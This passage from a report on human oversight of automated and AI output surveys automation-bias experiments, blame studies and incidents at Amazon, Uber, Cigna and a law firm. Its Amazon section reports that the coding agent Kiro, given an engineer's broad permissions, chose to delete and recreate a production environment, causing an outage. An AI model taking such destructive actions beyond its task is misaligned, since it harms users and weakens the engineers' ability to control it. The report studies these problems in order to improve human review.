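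However, some respondents probably described their best habits, or what they thought a responsible reviewer should do. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* recruited some of them from the collection of agents' pull requests that Yu and colleagues used, but did not match anyone's answers to their reviews. The groups also worked under different conditions. A volunteer who maintains an open-source project can ignore a poor submission for weeks, but that is much harder for an employee whose company is trying to double its merged changes.

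Developers told Dorner and colleagues that people would remain responsible for judging code after AI had done the routine checks. At the company He and colleagues studied, however, nearly a third of changes had no human reviewer by April 2026. If one of those changes fails, the developer who opened the pull request is the easiest person to hold accountable, but the review records do not show whether she read the code.

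## Experiments on checking automated output and on blaming the checker

Review records show who approved a change, but rarely whether that person would have noticed a fault. Experimenters can test this by planting errors and counting how many of them people catch. Psychologists began doing this in simulated cockpits in the 1990s, and researchers have since tested radiologists who read scans with AI. Participants in these experiments could usually see the evidence that would have exposed the error, whereas the shop's reviewer could not open the payment company's logs. The results therefore mostly show how well people check when they have access to the evidence.

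### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not report it, as when a code reviewer misses a fault because every automated check passed. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or even though other information contradicts it. For example, an AI tool might wrongly recommend deleting a safeguard as redundant, and the reviewer might agree without looking at what the safeguard does.

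*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each student completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, pressed buttons when their aircraft passed marked points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give bad instructions, but said that the gauges and the map were always right.

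The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, noticing about 59 per cent, while students without it missed only 0.18, noticing about 97 per cent. Elsewhere the report gives 65 per cent for students with the aid, but its overall scores fit the lower figure. The aid also gave wrong instructions on six other occasions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed them all.

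Lack of time does not explain the omissions. Students without the aid also had to keep steering and had only ten seconds to notice a gauge in the red zone, yet they noticed nearly everything. Those with the aid apparently doubted it in general but still did not check it in particular cases. On average, they guessed that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent.

Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. They answered this question after the flights, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves. Still, the result gives organisations that add automated checks reason to doubt that reviewers will feel as responsible as before.

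Overall, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it, because its correct announcements helped more than its mistakes hurt. The experiment counted every event equally, but at the shop, catching five extra spelling mistakes in error messages would not make up for missing one fault that charges customers twice.

### Reminders, training and a second person

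Organisations often respond to careless checking by telling people to check, or by adding another person. Skitka's second experiment tested both responses with 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. One group was told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and a second group was told that they had to. A third group also had to verify, but was first told what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. For half of the participants, the screen showed "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

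None of the interventions reduced omission errors. Only the explanation reduced commission errors, to an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.31 among students who were only ordered to verify and 3.84 among those who were allowed to. Neither the on-screen reminder nor the second person made a difference.

The second person also had a sheet of 75 multiplication problems to do, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. That makes the result more relevant to software teams, where a second reviewer usually has her own code to write. Skitka also cites research by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. If each of two reviewers assumes that the other has read the change properly, requiring both to approve it may add little.

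However, the experiment spread its 96 crews over twelve combinations of conditions, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. A second reviewer who knows something the first doesn't, such as how payment companies handle repeated requests, may also help much more than a second student watching the same gauges.

The orders and reminders on the students' screens had a weak effect. They were similar to the vendor terms that make customers responsible for evaluating AI output, and to notices beside the output saying that it may contain mistakes. The explanation worked better, but students who received it still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions.

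### How much expertise helps

Students flying a simulator have little experience to fall back on, but *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 practicing radiologists. They read 50 mammograms and gave each a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

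| Radiologists' experience | Number of readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They resisted the AI's wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced readers did, but still gave the wrong category in more than half of those cases. When the AI was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a manager who saw only those cases might conclude that experience was not worth paying for.

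These percentages probably do not apply directly to hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI. The simulated AI was also wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases. If inexperienced readers behaved the same way with a system that was wrong 2 per cent of the time, their overall accuracy would be about 78 per cent, compared with 62 per cent at the experiment's error rate. But readers who almost never saw the system fail might trust it even more.

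All the readings included a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how well the radiologists would have done alone. A wrong BI-RADS category also does not necessarily mean a missed cancer.

A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does include readings without AI. Nine readers each checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Among moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. Among very experienced readers, it was 19 of 30 both times.

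The most experienced readers resisted the AI completely in one experiment and only partly in the other. Chance could account for some of the difference, because Dratsch's study had only five very experienced readers and the aneurysm study had only thirty readings from this group. The tasks also differ, since deciding whether a marked bulge is an aneurysm is a narrower task than choosing a category for a whole mammogram.

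Both experiments suggest that assigning an expert helps, though even the "inexperienced" readers had some medical training in reading images. A developer who has never worked with payments knows less about the shop's fault than these readers knew about their scans. The experiments do not show how she would do, but there is little reason to expect her to do better than they did.

### When AI does the first check

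At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI tools came to review most pull requests. A person who reads a change after an AI reviewer has found nothing wrong risks the same omission errors as Skitka's students.

A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham tested this with mammograms in a pilot study published in July 2026, which AuntMinnie described in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Ten readers first interpreted the images without AI. Six weeks later, they read them again with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas and scored each one. Eye-tracking cameras recorded where they looked. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had missed.

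The median reader detected 71 per cent of those 14 cancers (about ten) without AI, but only 39 per cent (five or six) with it. The same readers saw the same images both times, and any memory of the first round should have helped them in the second. Most likely, the missing mark reassured them.

On the cancers the AI had missed, the readers also looked slightly less. Their gaze settled on a point 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, and stayed there for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These changes are small compared with the large drop in detection, so many readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless. If the same happens in code review, a progress bar that tracks which files the reviewer opened would not show the problem.

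False alarms had the opposite effect. In 14 cases, the AI marked an area although the patient had no cancer. Readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of these with the AI and only 21 per cent without it. In one example, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a normal mammogram when working alone, but only two did so when the AI showed three marks with scores of 35 per cent or less. The low scores may have reassured them. Chen and her colleagues suggest that vendors should concentrate on reducing missed cancers because readers may dismiss false alarms. They add that the tools should not produce more marks overall, since readers took a median of 34 seconds over cases with four or more marks and 25 over cases with none.

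The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and the study had only ten readers. It helps show how people go wrong when AI misses something, but it does not show whether a hospital using the tool would find more or fewer cancers overall.

Experiments on code review have found a similar tendency to focus on whatever the AI points out. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2025), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues observed 29 experts reviewing programs, with and without an automatically generated review as a starting point. Those who had one mostly accepted the issues it raised and tended to concentrate on the places it mentioned rather than search elsewhere. They found a larger number of minor issues than unaided reviewers did, but no additional serious ones, and they did not save time. At the shop, an AI review with six comments about naming and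 formatting could have kept the reviewer busy without helping her find the double payments.

Earlier work was more encouraging about AI's ability to find faults. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported that models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review it, but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. AI models have improved greatly since then, so these results are weak evidence of how many bugs a current model would miss. But the people in that experiment seem to have helped mainly by rejecting false alarms, which is also where the Nottingham readers did better with AI. An organisation that relies on people to find what its AI reviewer missed is giving them a harder task than rejecting false alarms.

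If a reviewer wrote down her own concerns before seeing the AI's comments, a clean result might be less likely to reassure her too early. This would take longer, and a reviewer with nine minutes for each change might not have time to do it properly.

### Whether accountability makes people check

If people check less because they feel the machine has taken over responsibility, making them answer for the result might lead them to check more. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using simulated flights with an automated aid. Participants made fewer errors of both kinds when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

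This is the strongest experimental support for approval rules that name a person. It also shows that what people are held accountable for matters. A company that questions reviewers about every delay, but about faults only when something goes badly wrong, has mostly made them accountable for speed, and they may learn to approve things quickly.

Wilkins (2019) reports in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* that Skitka and her co-authors describe accountability as pressure to attend to more information and to combine it in more complex ways. That pressure works only if there is more information to attend to. The participants were in a good position to respond to it because the instruments that could expose the aid's mistakes were on the screen.

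Suppose a reviewer could find half the faults in a batch of changes by reading carefully, but the other half depend on outside systems she can't see. If accountability raises the share of visible faults she catches from 40 to 60 per cent, she catches 30 per cent of all faults instead of 20. That is an improvement, but accountability doesn't help her catch the faults she can't see, which include the double payments.

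*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, by Shah and Bliss (2017), reports an experiment on accountability with a much less reliable aid. In a simulated combat task, 52 students identified targets with the help of an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable. Again, the students could look at the targets themselves.

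Results for professionals are less clear. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots on airline-style automation in *Automation Bias* (1998). Making pilots accountable as part of the experiment had no significant effect on their performance. However, some pilots said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation, and these pilots checked it more and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had reported a similar pattern among students and commercial pilots in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996).

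Pilots are already accountable to their airlines and regulators, and their own lives depend on their decisions, so an experimenter's questions may have done little to make them feel more accountable. The same could be true of developers who already know that colleagues can see their names on every approval. The researchers looked for a link between pilots' sense of accountability and their care after the experiment, so it is hard to tell whether feeling accountable made pilots more careful or careful pilots were more likely to feel accountable. An organisation can put a reviewer's name on a change, but she may still not feel responsible for the result, especially if she had no part in writing it.

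In most workplaces, nobody watches reviewers while they work. Wilkins notes that in earlier experiments the researcher was present as an authority figure, which may have made participants more obedient. He therefore had 40 participants play a computer game without an authority figure in the room. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared with an automated partner and in both partners' scores.

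Wilkins calls the results inconclusive. Only three of his eleven measures differed significantly between the groups, and his measure of accountability, how prepared participants felt to justify their decisions, was not among them. People who believe that nobody is collecting data may also see little reason to try, so the difference could reflect indifference in one group as much as accountability in the other. The experiment was also short, and Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long the effect lasts, which matters for a reviewer who approves changes every working day for years.

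Wilkins also draws on a review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999) of experiments on accountability between people. Accountability usually helped most when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves, and did not know what audience they would face. A reviewer rarely has either advantage in full. She may know that she could be questioned, but the questions usually come only after a failure, when she has already made her decision. She also knows her audience well, so if her manager wants the release out by Friday, approving it is the easiest decision to defend to him.

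A company could instead choose a few approvals at random each week and ask the reviewers to explain them to an engineer from another team. Reviewers would know in advance that they might be questioned, but not by whom or about which changes. None of these experiments tested such a scheme. If reviewers kept answering that they had not had time to read the code, that would also be useful for the company to know.

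### When a person and a machine both make mistakes

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) used hypothetical crashes to study how much people blame the checker after a failure. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a primary driver shared control with a secondary driver who could step in. Either driver could be a person or a machine. Participants then divided the blame.

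When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine shared control and both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The real crashes that prompted the research also involved shared control and mistakes by both. In the fatal Uber crash, neither the car nor the backup driver detected the pedestrian at first. A few seconds before the collision, the car determined that braking was necessary but did not brake, and the driver braked too late.

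This gives Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone some experimental support, because Awad and colleagues varied who had made a mistake and compared the responses. Their finding is narrower than hers, however, because observers put more blame on the machine than on the human when the machine alone was at fault.

In the shop's case, blame therefore depends largely on whether people think the reviewer made a mistake. If they regard her failure to find the fault as an error, the case resembles a crash in which both drivers failed, and the agent will probably receive less blame. If they accept that nothing on the pull request page could have warned her, only the agent has made a mistake, and it is likely to receive more of the blame. Writing "the reviewer failed to catch the fault" in an incident report will steer readers towards the first view, even if she could not have caught it.

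Blaming an agent is also odd, since it can't pay compensation or change the company's rules. The researchers were concerned about the company behind the machine. In *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said that the public and perhaps the courts would tend to absolve the technology and therefore the car's manufacturer, and suggested that regulation might be needed to correct this. "Absolve" is rather strong for a reduction in blame, and a court would hear evidence about the manufacturer's decisions that was missing from a short story about two drivers.

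Dividing blame between the two drivers also leaves out people who matter in a workplace, such as the manager who gave one reviewer 48 changes a day. Participants might have blamed both drivers less if they had read that someone else had assigned the backup driver a twelve-hour shift.

### Mock jurors and radiologists

Experiments with mock jurors are closer to the shop's situation because they concern a professional who reviews material with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study, led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 participants judged a hypothetical malpractice case about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist responsible when AI had found the abnormality. Bernstein said this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had missed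 the same abnormality without AI.

Mock jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable when AI had agreed with the reading than when it had disagreed, according to a summary by Penn State, whose researchers worked on the later study with Bernstein. The mistake and the harm to the patient were the same in both cases. Jurors seem to have treated the AI result as evidence of how easy the abnormality was to see.

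It is reasonable, up to a point, to count the AI's finding against a radiologist who missed the abnormality, because anything the software found was probably visible in the image. But the software may also flag many healthy scans. If 90 out of every 100 alarms are false, a radiologist who dismisses an alarm is usually right, and a mistaken dismissal looks much less careless. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors judged radiologists less severely when they saw the AI's error rates.

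A company that uses an AI code reviewer could keep the same information. If twenty-eight of the tool's thirty warnings in a week turned out to be groundless, an investigator should know that before criticising the human reviewer for dismissing a correct one. Without these figures, the correct warning will stand out in the records, and people will wonder how she could have ignored it.

The team's next study, *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims* (2026), varied how many times the radiologist reviewed the scan. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that nearly 75 per cent of mock jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reviewing the scan once, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had reviewed it twice.

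The second look did not help the patient, because the radiologist still missed the abnormality. It may have shown jurors that the radiologist had tried, although the study did not test why they were more lenient. Looking twice may well be good practice in medicine, where a first reading without AI could protect against the bias that the Nottingham study found. But an organisation could add a second look simply because it would look good in court. In the shop's case, a second reading of the diff would have taken another twenty minutes and revealed nothing about the payment company's delays.

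Grayson Baird, a co-author, worries that these reactions discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A reviewer who dismisses an AI warning takes a personal risk, while one who agrees with a clean AI report has some protection if the report is wrong. Automation bias already inclines people to agree with the machine, and fear of blame would give them another reason to, even when their own judgement is better.

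Blame for overriding a warning could make reviewers more cautious, which would be welcome if the warnings were usually correct. If most are false, the company does needless rework. But if the AI reports no problem, a reviewer with a vague doubt about the payment change might keep it to herself, and she would look less culpable for her silence afterwards.

### Judging someone who could not have known

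AJMC (2026) notes that the second jury study has limited generalisability and cannot predict outcomes in real cases. Real jurors would hear expert witnesses and talk to one another before deciding. The study also leaves open whether a second look would reduce liability when the AI has missed the abnormality too. The double payments are closest to that situation, since the automated tests passed and the reviewer found nothing. The earlier study suggests that jurors would be more lenient towards the reviewer because the tests had passed.

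The shop's reviewer, however, is more likely to answer to her managers than to a jury. Her managers know more about code and her workload than a mock juror would. They also have more at stake, because blaming her for a careless approval is easier than explaining why they assigned an agent to work on payments. Participants in the blame experiments never judged a failure they had helped to cause.

The radiologists in these cases also had the scan, so jurors could reasonably ask why they missed what the software detected. An answer such as tiredness or haste would still leave them open to criticism. The reviewer can answer that the evidence was in logs she had no permission to open. Anyone who accepts this has much less reason to blame her, but they first have to learn that the logs existed and that she could not open them, and her approval does not show either fact.

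An investigator could accidentally make the reviewer look worse by giving the old diff to a newer AI model after the double payments, along with a description of what went wrong. The model might immediately identify the missing label on repeated requests. This would resemble the case in which AI found what the radiologist missed, but the reviewer had neither the model nor the description when she approved the change. A fairer test would give several developers with her experience the same diff among twenty others, with no hint and nine minutes for each change. If none of them found the fault, her managers would have a good reason to look elsewhere for the cause.

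## Incident reports: who could check and who was held to account

Employers, prosecutors and judges have had to decide what to do about people who were supposed to check a machine's work. Outages at Amazon, a fatal crash at Uber, insurance denials at Cigna and court filings with invented citations are documented well enough to compare who had authority, what that person could have checked, who bore the consequences and what changed afterwards. Only Amazon's case involved an AI agent that writes and runs code. Uber was testing a self-driving car, Cigna's software matched codes against a list, and the lawyers had used a chatbot.

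### Amazon's outages

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, stopped working for some customers. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to Reuters' summary of the report, engineers had allowed Kiro to make the changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

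A second person normally had to approve such changes. Amazon employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions as that engineer. In this incident and one other, the engineers did not need anyone else's approval, according to a repost of the article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

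Amazon disputed the cause in a public reply. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, Amazon had earlier told the *Financial Times* that the engineer in the December incident had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

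The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than the tone of the dispute suggests. The engineer's permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and if the newspaper is right, Kiro chose to do so. An engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage by hand, but most would probably hesitate before deleting the whole environment to fix a cost calculator.

By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, but it is unclear from Amazon's reply whether it did so this time. If it did, the engineer's check was much easier than that of the shop's reviewer, because a request to delete something is itself a warning. If it did not, the best chance to prevent the outage was earlier, when someone set the permissions.

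An AWS spokesperson said that "Kiro puts developers in control" because users configure which actions it can take, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. Vendors' contracts divide responsibility in much the same way, but here Amazon was both the vendor and the user's employer. Blaming user error protects the reputation of a product Amazon sells, which fits Elish's description of a moral crumple zone. However, Amazon did not name the engineer, and it mentioned no penalty in its reply.

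Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. This was a sensible response in this case, because the danger was visible in the request. A colleague asked to approve the deletion of a working environment would have had a good chance of stopping it, even with only a minute to review it.

The second dispute concerned Amazon's shopping site. Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week. Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers* says one outage lasted six hours and kept shoppers from seeing prices, opening their accounts or checking out.

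The *Financial Times* obtained internal emails and a briefing note about a meeting on the outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each affected a lot at once, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The newspaper also reported a new rule requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* points out that Amazon already reviewed code, so the new part would be an approval specifically for AI-assisted work.

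Amazon denied introducing any such rule. In a second public reply, it said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said its own systems had let the engineering team's error spread further than it should have. It also said that it had updated its internal guidance and that the *Financial Times* had corrected some of its original claims.

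The outages and the one case of bad advice are well established, but nobody independent has settled whether the sign-off rule and the wider pattern are real. The newspaper had internal documents, but a briefing note written before a meeting may contain guesses that the meeting then rejects. Amazon knows far more about the causes, but it has a commercial interest because it sells AI tools. According to Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding*, CNBC reported that someone removed the reference to generative AI from the meeting document before the meeting. Amazon might have been correcting a mistake or avoiding embarrassment.

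A rule like the reported one might have helped with the wiki, since a senior engineer is more likely to know that a page is out of date. But it would also have made senior engineers accountable for changes they might not have time to check. Suppose a senior engineer has six junior colleagues who each make five AI-assisted changes a day. At 20 minutes per change, checking them all would take her ten hours. A repost titled *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* says several Amazon engineers had told the *Financial Times* that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day. Senior engineers handling those incidents would have even less time to review changes.

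### Uber's fatal test drive

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the system, and to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

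| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The car detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 | The car determined that a collision was imminent but did not make an emergency stop |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer away |

Vasquez was in a much better position to check than the shop's reviewer. The evidence she needed was on the road in front of her, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She spent 34 per cent of the trip glancing at her phone, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). The NTSB ruled out fatigue, impairment and lack of experience as factors.

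But Uber had made her the last safeguard while disabling others. The car, a Volvo, came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off while its own system was driving. When Volvo simulated the crash, its systems avoided it in 17 of 20 tests, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*. Uber relied on the operator to step in when a crash was imminent but did not design its system to alert her, as Fortune (2018) reported from the NTSB's preliminary findings.

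Uber had also stopped sending a second operator in each car. According to the NTSB, this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed someone who might have noticed the danger. The company filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB called long periods of visual distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had not done enough to guard against this, even though it expected the system it was testing to fail sometimes.

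The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign fault, so the order of these findings is not a ranking of blame. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*.

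Prosecutors charged the operator, Vasquez, but not Uber. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, who took over the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

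The prosecutor decided not to charge Uber eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report, and so did not have its full findings about the company's safety culture. Those findings might not have changed the decision, since a company can manage risk badly without committing a crime. Still, the only person convicted was the operator behind the wheel.

Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because she could have watched the road and chose to look at her phone. It is fair to blame her for that, but less fair to blame her for Uber's decision to rely on one person's unbroken attention in a car that would not warn her.

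Uber's changes after the crash mostly addressed the wider system. It put a second operator back in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's warning and braking systems available while Uber's system was driving. The NTSB considered these changes improvements. When the NTSB reported 20 months after the crash, Arizona had not developed a safety-focused approval process for testing self-driving cars.

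### Cigna's batch denials

When an American health insurer refuses to pay for treatment on medical grounds, many states require a doctor to review the claim first. At the insurer Cigna, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, as ProPublica reported in 2023 in a joint investigation with The Capitol Forum. Former employees described a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", that worked roughly as follows:

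1. Cigna kept a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it considered each one acceptable.
2. Software compared the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis.
3. If the two did not match, the software marked the claim for denial.
4. A medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. That is faster than the reported average, but a doctor could not read a file at either pace.

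The doctors had the authority to make medical decisions and the training to judge a claim. But they lacked time, and former employees said the doctors did not see patients' records in this process. ProPublica reported that one medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which is about 40 hours of work at 1.2 seconds per claim. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken about 10,000 hours, or roughly thirty doctors working full time for those two months.

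Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors. Under the usual process, a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to handle, so it had been cheaper to pay many small claims. Cigna expected that adding one nerve test to the list would let it refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid. This would save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim, which is less than a full review might have cost. Cigna gave its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had handled.

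Cigna told ProPublica that the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them was "incorrect". Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payments to doctors for common, relatively low-cost procedures. On a separate page about the system, Cigna says that 94 per cent of the claims it reviews this way are paid automatically, that denials from these reviews make up less than 1 per cent of its total claims, and that the technology uses neither algorithms nor AI. It also says that the review happens after treatment and that patients who used doctors in its network should not have to pay when it refuses a claim.

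These figures do not conflict with ProPublica's. If 300,000 denials were 6 per cent of the claims that went through PxDx, the system handled about five million claims in two months and approved most of them, which would help doctors waiting for payment. But the high approval rate does not explain how anyone reviewed the 300,000 claims that Cigna refused.

The case of Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, suggests that the codes do not always settle whether a claim should be paid, so they may not always justify a fast review. Cigna refused his claim for a $350 vitamin D test, which confirmed that he had a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records had not shown a deficiency before the test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his records and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's decision shows that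 slowing reviews down is not enough if doctors apply a bad rule.

Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal a PxDx denial, according to a company document that ProPublica obtained. A patient who pays the bill instead of appealing bears the cost of any mistake, and Cigna may never learn of it.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. They alleged that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plan's wording cannot be read to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

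The ruling is narrow. At this stage, the judge had to assume that most of the patients' allegations were true, and he was interpreting a promise in a particular kind of plan. He did not decide how much time a doctor must spend, or whether Cigna's doctors had left the decision to the software. But his reasoning could matter wherever an organisation promises that a specific kind of expert will make a decision, because the organisation may not have kept that promise if the expert only signed off on a decision she didn't make.

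The patients also lost on important points. Cigna presented evidence that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. Those three had no evidence to the contrary, so the judge dismissed their challenges to the use of PxDx. He also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits, because they had not identified terms in their plans that covered the treatments.

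In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary but denied that it was an "algorithm". Whether PxDx is an algorithm matters less than who made the decision, because a simple list can leave a doctor with as little to do as an advanced AI model can.

The case continues with two plaintiffs, after a third left in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). In a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) later that month, the parties asked for a new schedule under which the plaintiffs would seek permission on 29 October to represent a larger class of patients. The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

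The lawsuit is against Cigna's companies, and no medical director is a named defendant. This is almost the reverse of the Uber case, in which the prosecutor pursued the individual and not the company. ProPublica later reported that a congressional committee and several regulators had begun asking Cigna about PxDx in 2023.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Some lawyers have signed court filings with citations that an AI chatbot invented. Unlike the shop's reviewer, they could have found the problem by looking up the cases.

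The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury suit against an airline. Steven Schwartz, one of the passenger's lawyers, used ChatGPT for research. It supplied court decisions that did not exist, and he cited them in a filing. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not looked up the cases.

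Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases and told the court. The judge, Kevin Castel, ordered LoDuca to provide copies. LoDuca and Schwartz submitted texts that ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and made them write to their client and to the real judges ChatGPT had named as authors of the fake decisions. He said that using AI for help was not improper in itself, but that lawyers had a duty to ensure their filings were accurate. He also made clear that the two lawyers would have been in a much better position if they had admitted the mistake promptly.

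LoDuca's role was close to a code reviewer's. A colleague had prepared the work and LoDuca's name made it official, but he checked only its surface. Unlike the code reviewer, he had a practical way to check the rest. The firm had limited access to federal cases through its research service, so looking them up might have taken some effort, but a filing cites a manageable number of cases. At ten minutes each, he could have looked for six cases in an hour, and failing to find one anywhere would have been an obvious warning.

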